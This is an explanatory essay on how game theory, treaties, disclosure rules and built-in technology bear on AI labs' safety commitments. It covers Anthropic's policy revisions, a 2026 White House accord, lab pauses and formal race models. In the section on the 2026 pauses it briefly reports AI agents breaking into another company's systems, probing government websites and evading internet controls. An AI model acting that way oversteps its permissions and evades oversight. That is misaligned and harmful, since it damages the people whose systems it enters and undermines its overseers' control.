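# Can treaties, mandatory disclosure and built-in technology change the incentives of AI labs?

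## What makes a commitment binding on an AI lab?

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They publish promises about how they will keep their models from doing harm, but they also compete for customers, investors and computing power. Keeping such a promise usually takes time or money, so a lab that loosens one may gain an advantage, and a lab that expects its rivals to loosen theirs has a reason to do so first. Proposals to change these incentives include agreements between states or between firms, laws that force a lab to disclose when it loosens a constraint, and safety measures built into chips, models or hosting. All aim to make promises binding, and the theory of how to do that is much older than AI.

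A safeguard is a measure or rule that limits the harm a model can do, such as a test before release, a security standard or a promise to pause training. A safety-reducing move is a lab's decision to drop, weaken or skip a safeguard it had kept or promised. Mark Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, gives two examples: OpenAI cut the time it spent testing models before release, and Anthropic gave up a safety guarantee for new models, citing its competitors' speed. Moving a trained model to less secure servers to save money would also count. Some of these decisions are defensible, since a test can turn out to measure nothing useful, but outsiders often cannot tell which ones are.

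### Why a promise needs a price

The standard account of commitment comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). He imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. If the buyer just announces that he will go no higher, the seller won't believe him, because the seller knows that he would. But if the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, any higher price would cost him over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. The seller can see that the bet has changed the buyer's incentives, and so believes him.

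Schelling also noted that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. A commitment therefore holds only as long as whoever could release the promiser is unwilling or unable to do so. A lab that can rewrite its published policy on its own can release itself, so the policy binds it only to the extent that changing it would damage the lab's reputation.

The buyer uses commitment to get a lower price from the seller. Rival labs need commitment for something closer to what Schelling calls a promise, which an agreement requires whenever it leaves someone an incentive to cheat. His example is a corporation's "right" to be sued. A company that no one could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract, because the other side couldn't rely on its word. Where no court or audience can hold the parties to their word, they may have to change the physical circumstances.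 Schelling suggests that two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to destroy its usefulness.

A commitment is binding when someone other than the promiser can detect and punish a breach, or when the promiser no longer has the means to break it. Schelling points out that, to make breaches visible, parties often have to write a bargain around something observable, with somewhat arbitrary limits, even when that is not what they really care about. An inspector can check whether a lab kept a promise to "run these tests for 30 days before release", but not a promise to "test responsibly".

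### Two labs and one safeguard

Suppose two labs, A and B, must each decide whether to keep or drop the same safeguard without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below are invented, and the first number in each cell is A's.

| | B keeps | B drops |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A drops** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B keeps the safeguard, A gets 6 by keeping it too and 8 by dropping it. If B drops it, A gets 1 by keeping it and 3 by dropping it. A therefore gains 2 by dropping the safeguard whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both drop it and get 3 each, though both would have preferred the 6 they could have had by keeping it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines as a game in which each player's preferences, from best to worst, are to defect alone, to cooperate together, to defect together,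 and to cooperate alone.

Now let an outsider, say a regulator, detect a drop with probability *p* and impose a penalty *F* when it does. Dropping still gains 2, but it carries an expected cost of *p* times *F*. The safeguard survives only if

*pF* > 2.

The penalty *F* must exceed 4 if the regulator catches half of all breaches, 8 if it catches one in four, and 20 if it catches one in ten.

In theory a large enough fine can make up for poor detection, but in practice there is a limit to *F*. Thomas observes that labs will discount liability for a catastrophe because they could not pay the damages anyway. If the most a court could take in the example were the 8 that a lab wins by being the only one to drop the safeguard, a one-in-four chance of detection would not deter at all. Mistakes also raise the penalty needed to deter. If the regulator also punishes 5 percent of the labs that kept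 the safeguard, deterrence depends on the difference between the two probabilities of punishment, and the required penalty rises from 8 to 10. Better detection helps with both problems, which is one reason so much of the debate about AI agreements is about verification, meaning checks by others that a party does what it has agreed or declared.

The penalty also has to apply to both labs. If only A faces it, A keeps the safeguard, B drops it, and A gets 1 instead of the 3 it would have had with no regulator. The same happens if A binds itself voluntarily and B does not. Schelling analyses a game with this structure and concludes that, when the parties move simultaneously, both must be able to make enforceable promises.

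### When dropping alone does not pay

Suppose the other payoffs stay the same, but a lab that drops the safeguard alone gets 5 instead of 8, perhaps because it loses customers or an accident becomes more likely.

| | B keeps | B drops |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **A drops** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B keeps its commitment, A now gets 6 by keeping its own and 5 by dropping it. If B drops its commitment, A gets 3 by dropping too and 1 by keeping. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a hare alone. The game has two stable outcomes, both labs keeping and both labs dropping, and both labs prefer the first. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) attributes defection in a stag hunt to fear that the other player will defect, and defection in a prisoner's dilemma to both fear and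 greed.

Let *q* be the probability A gives to B keeping the safeguard. Keeping it is worth 6*q* + 1(1 − *q*) to A, and dropping it is worth 5*q* + 3(1 − *q*), so A does better by keeping it when *q* is above two-thirds. That is a high threshold for two firms that distrust each other, and a lab that thought the odds were even would drop the safeguard. The threshold is harder to meet with more labs. Suppose there are five, and the rest lose the benefit if even one drops the safeguard. If A thinks each of its four rivals is 90 percent likely to keep it, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is about 66 percent, just below the threshold, so A drops it.

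Labs can get stuck in a bad outcome even when everyone understands the good one. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Roger Myerson (2009) describes a stag hunt in which a lone reformer who acts as if the good outcome already prevailed cuts his own payoff from 20 to 0. Myerson argues that nobody can fix this alone. Everyone's expectations have to change, which usually requires a leader the players accept.

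Much less outside help is needed here, though. With a penalty in place, the confidence A needs falls to (2 − *pF*)/3. At a one-in-four chance of detection, a penalty of 2 lowers it from two-thirds to one-half. The same penalty would not change either lab's choice in the prisoner's dilemma, where the expected penalty has to exceed 2. A one-sided commitment also works here, although it failed in the prisoner's dilemma. If A can show that it cannot drop the safeguard, B's best reply is to keep its own.

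### What each mechanism changes

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then all at OpenAI, give a general version of this comparison in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They list five things that make a company more likely to cooperate: more trust that the other will, a better payoff when both cooperate, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from defecting alone, and a worse payoff when both defect. In the example, trust is *q* and the other four are the numbers in the table. A mechanism that changes none of the five will not change what the labs do.

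Laws and treaties mainly reduce what a lab gains by dropping a commitment. They can raise the penalty, *F*, through fines or the loss of permission to sell a model, and raise the chance of being caught, *p*, through inspections.

Disclosure raises *p*, the probability of detection, sometimes nearly to 1, but it doesn't itself impose a penalty. In a prisoner's dilemma, it therefore deters a lab only if customers, investors, courts or regulators react to what they learn. In an assurance game, disclosure can also show a lab that its rivals are keeping their safeguards, which gives it reason to keep its own. But disclosure can also do harm. Askell and colleagues warn that both gains and losses of trust can reinforce themselves, and one lab's published retreat may persuade the next to follow.

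Built-in technology makes dropping the safeguard impossible or expensive. If undoing a limit costs a lab some amount *k*, the condition in the first game becomes *k* + *pF* > 2. The lab pays *k* whether or not it is caught, so at a one-in-four chance of detection, one unit of *k* deters as much as four units of fine. A lock that costs 3 to remove would hold even with no inspector. This advantage depends on *k* really being that high for a well-funded company with excellent engineers.

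### Which game are the labs in?

The most common evidence in this debate, that labs are under competitive pressure, does not show which game they are playing. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company is under intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow". We would expect this pressure in either game, since a lab that keeps its safeguard alone gets 1 in both tables. The games differ in what a lab would do if it were sure that its rivals would hold back, and no lab has yet been in that position.

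It would help to know how much a lead is worth and how far a rival can get when the leader slows down. Askell and colleagues assume at least a moderate advantage to moving first, but they note that companies that enter a market late often do better, and they leave open whether AI labs face a collective action problem at all. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could learn less from released models and from methods that others have already proven. If that is right, a follower gains less from a leader's restraint than the first table implies, because the follower has less to copy.

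A lab's incentive to keep a commitment also depends on how much of the danger falls on the lab itself. If a lab that alone drops its commitment runs an added risk *x* of losing everything, its expected payoff is 8(1 − *x*), which is below 6 when *x* is more than one in four. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a similar pattern in a much fuller model: only racing is stable when disaster risk is low, only restraint is stable when it is high, and both are stable in between. It also finds that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal capabilities.

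The labs may instead prefer everyone dropping the safeguard to everyone keeping it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes this ordering, known as Deadlock. In each round of its race game, players get 2 each if both play unsafe and 1 each if both play safe. Over the whole race, two players who always play safe get 59 each, and two who always play unsafe get 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so safe play gives the better expected result only if the risk of disaster exceeds about 13 percent. Labs in a Deadlock would have no use for assurance, and any binding rule would have to be imposed from outside, against their wishes.

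Taken at face value, the labs' requests for regulation are evidence against Deadlock. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that on 30 November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for shared limits, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted them in law. A lab in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game would want such limits, because its payoff would be 6 rather than 3. So would a lab that hoped to impose costs on its smaller competitors, and David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, interprets Amodei's plan this way.

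What makes a commitment binding probably differs from one safeguard to the next, though this is only a guess. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. A lab might well face a prisoner's dilemma when it considers delaying a training run and a stag hunt when it considers a common security standard.

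### States, firms and future managers

The example treats each lab as a single player, but binding mechanisms can target very different parties. A treaty binds states, and it applies to a lab only once a government turns it into domestic rules. No court can reliably collect a fine from a great power, so the penalty for breaking a treaty is mostly how other states respond.

A firm is easier to punish because it has assets, customers and a legal address. But Askell and colleagues note that AI companies can generally relocate easily, so a strict national law may lead countries to compete for them by offering more lenient rules.

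A firm's future management may be the hardest party to bind. The people who sign a safety promise are seldom the ones who will face the temptation to break it, and their successors inherit the power to amend it. Schelling's *Egonomics, or the art of self-management* describes the same problem in individuals, who put things out of reach or hand authority to a trustworthy friend when they do not trust their later selves. A lab could similarly accept a hardware limit whose key it does not hold, or require an outside body's consent before anyone weakens a safeguard. Either arrangement fails if the new managers can buy back the key or replace the outside body.

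The people with a say in a lab's decisions can change quickly, as they did at Anthropic. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the company listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Eleven days later, Amodei announced in an essay that it would postpone the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Because the delay is voluntary, the company can also end it on its own. Amodei argued in the same essay that voluntary measures are not enough.

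## Have voluntary safety promises held?

AI labs have made voluntary safety promises since 2023, some jointly to governments and some in their own policies. Among the promises that would be expensive to keep, the best known was Anthropic's promise to stop training or releasing models that it could not make safe enough. Anthropic withdrew it in February 2026, having never had to stop training a model because of it. Yet later that year, both Anthropic and OpenAI held back planned work without being legally required to.

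### Early promises and their scores

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, and sixteen companies eventually signed them. The commitments included testing models before release and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and graded each company on its public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. Companies did especially badly on protecting weights, averaging 17 percent, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero.

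A company that guards its model weights well but publishes nothing about it also gets a zero, so these scores are weak evidence that companies broke their promises and better evidence that outsiders could not have detected it if they had.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, documents that describe the dangers a lab tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Stelling and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ran from 8 to 35 percent. The criteria were stricter than the Seoul commitments, so a low grade reflects the quality of a framework more than a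 company's compliance. But one of the most common gaps was that companies did not specify the capabilities at which they would pause, which made the most demanding of the Seoul promises almost impossible to check.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted of if-then commitments. If a model became able to help someone make a dangerous weapon, for example, Anthropic would need stricter protections against misuse and theft. The company grouped these protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, each stricter than the last. If its models became too capable for its existing protections, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this passage in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version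 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still called the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

The policy did delay at least one launch, though only by a few days. In February 2025 Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that the company's next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were about to release their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, he held the launch for tests anyway and later called the decision "painful". After almost a week the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it.

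On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI, compare it with what came before. The main differences are these:

| | Old policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Pausing** | Anthropic would pause if it lacked the safeguards a model required | No promise to pause |
| **Protecting weights from state-backed thieves** | Anthropic's own commitment, at a higher capability level | Recommendation to the whole industry |
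| **Models that can automate AI research** | Anthropic would explain how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels | Recommendation that developers make a "strong argument" about safety |
| **Existing ASL-3 protections** | Required, with an exception for competition | Required whatever rivals do |
| **Public reporting** | Reports on particular models and safeguards | Regular reports on overall risk, and a public list of safety goals |

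Anthropic also raised the capability level at which its rules on automated research apply. Under the old policy, the first threshold was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. The new policy has a single threshold, a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not remove any existing protection. It did change the starting point for future ones. Under the old policy, the company started with a high standard and could lower it if competitors did not adopt something similar. Now it starts with a lower standard and will raise it only if others raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

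In return, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months on the danger from its public models and from some that it uses only internally. It also promised a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals on which it publicly grades itself. Anthropic says these goals are not hard commitments. It must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the model is extremely capable and the company has removed a significant amount from the published text.

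Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, issued on 29 April 2026, gave outsiders slightly more power. It lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, still separates the recommendations to the industry from the company's own plans.

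### Was Anthropic right to change it?

Anthropic (2026) gave another reason for the new policy besides competition. The company said it had hoped that governments and other labs would agree to act when a model crossed one of its thresholds, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were out before the results came in.

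Anthropic also thought that no company could meet the higher standards alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which had reported that the strictest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Meanwhile, governments had moved slowly. Anthropic argued that if it stopped and others did not, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

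Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, goes further and considers the original design a mistake. He argues that a company can seldom tell years ahead which commitments will be good for safety, and that a rigid commitment encourages people to meet its wording rather than its purpose. He also worried about the old policy's effect on the company's judgement. If staff had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, Anthropic might have had to stop development, possibly for years, so Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked those capabilities. He does not think that anyone made an unreasonable call. He prefers ambitious but achievable goals, and expects people to work towards them to avoid embarrassment and poor performance reviews.

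Karnofsky also denies that the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. But a player in a prisoner's dilemma would do the same. He presumably means that these companies would not want a pause even if everyone joined it, which would make their position closer to the game called Deadlock.

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They still think that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have drawn attention from the public and perhaps regulators, and they doubt that a report admitting to high risk would do the same. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing similar reports. But they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they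 prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would break. They think Anthropic could have made more firm commitments that are easy to keep, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases its most capable models.

Mowshowitz agrees that it was better to admit the change early, and he doesn't argue that Anthropic should have paused merely because it had said it would. He objects that people relied on the promise. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the company, who says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. He also quotes an exchange in which Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, rebuked someone who doubted that the conditions for a pause were clear. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic gained support and recruits from the impression that the policy was binding, much as it had earlier benefited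 from a widespread belief that it would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. He concludes that the new policy contains statements of intent but no commitments.

Karnofsky is correct that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. Because of that right, only the risk to its reputation held the company to its promise. But Mowshowitz's complaint is still valid, because the company let people believe that the promise was harder to break than it was.

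### Promises that depend on rivals

Even the old policy had an exception for competition. In 2023 Anthropic limited it to an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund describe how the second version broadened it, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. To use the exception, the company would have had to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate, but it rewrote the policy instead. Mowshowitz points out that the rewrite went further than the exception, which required a rival to get to the threshold first.

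Other labs have reserved similar freedoms. Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stricter than the other developer's. In February 2025, a year before Anthropic's reclassification, Google DeepMind had already presented some protections in its Frontier Safety Framework as recommendations to the industry, and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too.

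A conditional promise can in principle deter a rival. If lab B knows that lab A will drop a safeguard in response to B dropping one, B can't expect to keep its advantage, so it may leave its safeguards in place. This only works if both labs can see when the condition is met, but these clauses leave that judgement to the lab that would benefit from using them. If a lab may act because a rival is "about to" cross a threshold, it can act on a forecast alone. OpenAI's requirement to stay stricter than the rival is a useful limit, because if every lab adopted it, none could respond with weaker safeguards than those of the lab that loosened first.

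Version 3.0 also has a condition that works in the other direction. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's protections are more effective, it will make a significant effort to match them, provided the cost is comparable. This could spread good practices that are cheap, but it gives no lab a reason to be the first to adopt an expensive one.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.) As Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out, the companies agreed to four layers of control:

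- They will monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend, during training and use.
- An internal team will check that the monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and oversee the repairs.

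None of these layers sets a level of risk at which a company has to stop. The signatories also did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, although they will meet regularly to develop standards. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. It created no legal requirements, but its text says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

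On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. It is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by early February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). On 3 December officials met the signatories to discuss how to carry out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire their auditors by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day.

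These dates make the accord easier to check than most earlier promises. By January anyone will be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but it will be much harder to tell whether the auditor saw enough or whether the company acted on the findings. Amodei had compared outside monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision. Twelve days before the signing, Karpf (2026) replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. An auditor under the accord could make problems more likely to be detected, but the companies have agreed to no penalties for what the auditor finds.

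A related promise is already in some doubt. In September Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access. By 2 December Mowshowitz was reporting that the labs had not given the evaluators the full access they had promised.

### The pauses of 2026

Karnofsky did not expect a policy like Anthropic's to lead any frontier company to slow down significantly on its own. The events of 2026 at least partly challenge the broader view that competition rules out restraint.

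OpenAI's pauses followed a series of incidents. In July its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In late September it halted training and some other uses of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India connected this decision to an agent that had evaded internet controls on 20 September, while the Associated Press connected it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. On 28 September OpenAI stopped the release of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

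The pauses were real restraint, but they may not have required much altruism. A lab whose agents have broken into another company has reason to expect lawsuits, investigations and lost customers if it carries on and they do it again. In terms of the model from the previous section, the incidents raised the lab's estimate of its own losses, and caution becomes the profitable choice when that estimate is high enough. The pauses are therefore little evidence of how labs would respond to dangers that have not yet caused an embarrassing incident.

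Anthropic's delay is better evidence on this point. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei again called a general pause infeasible and undesirable, but argued that the labs had to slow down. The company moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. He said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the decision, although Anthropic had disclosed earlier in the year that its models had got into other organisations' systems during tests. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work and set up restricted computing clusters to make its models' weights harder to steal.

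Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial, because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up nearly half of a three-month gap. But WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, also cites an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At double the speed, even a company that stopped all work for six weeks would make almost 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it had the year before, and Anthropic delayed only one stage of one model.

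Outsiders also can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one group of models and was about to use its computers for the later stages anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be so egregious that someone inside would expose it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original November date. Anthropic had continued to release new versions of its products, including two models on 9 November.

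Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, though Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons. One day's price is poor evidence of whether investors objected. Amodei argues that responsible behaviour helps a company recruit. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. If he is right, the labs have a private incentive to keep some safeguards, particularly those that job candidates can see.

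Anthropic has also shown longer restraint. Tech Trenches reports that it held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and that Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company a significant part of a several-month lead. Mowshowitz had said in April that he would publicly admit he was wrong about the new policy if Anthropic ever made an important sacrifice by pausing for an extended period. It is debatable whether six weeks of pretraining meets that test.

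There are two reasons not to generalise from these cases. First, we know about the pauses that labs announced, but not about the times a lab considered waiting and went ahead. Second, Anthropic delayed after OpenAI, its closest rival, had already slowed down, so it had less to lose by waiting. That would fit an assurance game, in which a lab is more willing to hold back when others do. We don't know what Anthropic would have done if OpenAI had been training at full speed.

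The most credible statement about the delay came before Amodei's essay, in the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October for its share sale. Anthropic told investors there that it was delaying pretraining "for more than a month" to protect its weights. Tech Trenches believes the delay was real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk would not stop Anthropic from deciding in January that its safeguards were good enough.

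## What do models of a technology race predict?

With a formal model, researchers can change one feature of a race and hold the rest fixed, which lets them address questions that the pauses of 2026 left open. In the two-lab example, each lab could only keep a safeguard or drop it. In several of the models below, competitors choose how much safety to give up or how fast to go, and the chance of disaster follows from those choices. The models' results differ on some points that matter for policy, including whether a race is safer when rivals know each other's progress.

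### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

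A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, and 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *µ* measures how much skill matters. Giving up all safety adds 1 to a team's score, so when *µ* is small, a reckless team can beat a much more capable one.

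In the simplest case no team knows any capability, even its own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now less safe, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when

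*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or at full safety if this number is above 1. The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − *µ*/(*en*), which rises with the number of teams and with enmity, and falls when skill matters more. With *µ* and *e* both at 1, it is 50 percent for two teams and 75 percent for four.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know more. A team that knows only its own capability chooses more safety the more capable it is, because a strong team can afford to. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. With a lead of *Δ*, it chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*, which is just low enough that the runner-up has nothing to gain by cutting its own safety to overtake. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

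| Teams (*n*) | Skill (*µ*) | Enmity (*e*) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams know nobody's capabilities, including their own, because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting safety would win it the race. Once teams know their own capabilities, learning their rivals' can raise the risk further, as it does in the second row. When teams know only their own capabilities, weak teams take the risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind. Both situations become rarer as skill matters more, but the chance of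 a close race falls more slowly than the chance that every team is weak. In the last row, where enmity and the importance of skill are both low, making capabilities public is safer than keeping them private.

Adding teams can also reduce the risk in one unusual case. When each team knows only its own capability, with *e* at 0.5 and *µ* at 4, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team. In most cases fewer teams are safer, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge.

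The information in the model is about capability. Each team already predicts correctly how much safety a rival of any given capability will choose, so the model doesn't show what happens when a lab learns that a rival has secretly dropped a safeguard. It therefore gives no reason to oppose making labs disclose their safeguards, but it suggests some caution about disclosures that also reveal how close a lab is to overtaking the leader.

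### When the leader can lose

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck matter too. They model two states, and give state *i* a chance of winning equal to

e^(*mk*ᵢ) / (e^(*mk*ᵢ) + e^(*mk*ⱼ)),

where e is the usual mathematical constant, *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss. As *m* grows, the state with the higher score becomes certain to win, and the model turns into the earlier one. At *m* = 6, a state that gains a lead of 0.1 by cutting safety wins about 65 percent of the time.

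In both models, enmity makes a race more dangerous, and a race is never safer when competitors know only their own capabilities than when they know nothing. The models differ on what happens when everyone's capabilities become public. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that states then compete less if they turn out to be far apart, but both cut safety sharply if they turn out to be close. When decisiveness is low, cutting safety gains them little, so even close rivals remain fairly careful and publicity lowers the overall risk. When decisiveness is high, the added danger between close rivals can outweigh the benefit of less competition between distant ones. In a simulation with high enmity, publicity began to raise the overall risk at *m* = 6.

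The advice therefore depends on the stage of the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in a new field, where nobody knows how effort turns into success, and high near the end. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 an atomic bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the United States knew enough to forecast how long a bomb would take, and it increased its spending drastically. Nobody has measured *m* for frontier AI, so we don't know which side of the threshold the labs are on.

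Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with other historical races. In the 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, perhaps hoping that the United States would give up. The US Air Force believed that it was far behind, and the United States built missiles rapidly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the race might not have happened if the Soviet Union had credibly revealed how many it had. But the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, four years after learning that it was ahead, which is hard to explain with a model in which countries race because they fear they are behind. The space race fits the model better. The Soviet Union launched a satellite publicly, and the United States, which was close behind, hurried to launch its own within four months. These cases show that the mechanism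 is plausible, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it, and nobody measured decisiveness or enmity independently.

Two extensions of the model seem especially relevant to AI labs. In the basic version, only the winner can cause a disaster. In the first extension, the loser's tests are dangerous too, so each state benefits less from its own caution and both choose less safety. This probably fits the labs better, since they all train and release powerful models. In the second extension, states differ in how bad they think a disaster would be. A state that fears disaster more still lowers its safety when it faces a careless rival, and a cautious lab might do the same.

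### Promises that labs may refuse to make

In both models, competitors choose their safety once and cannot make promises. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when competitors can promise to be safe and face punishment only if they break the promise.

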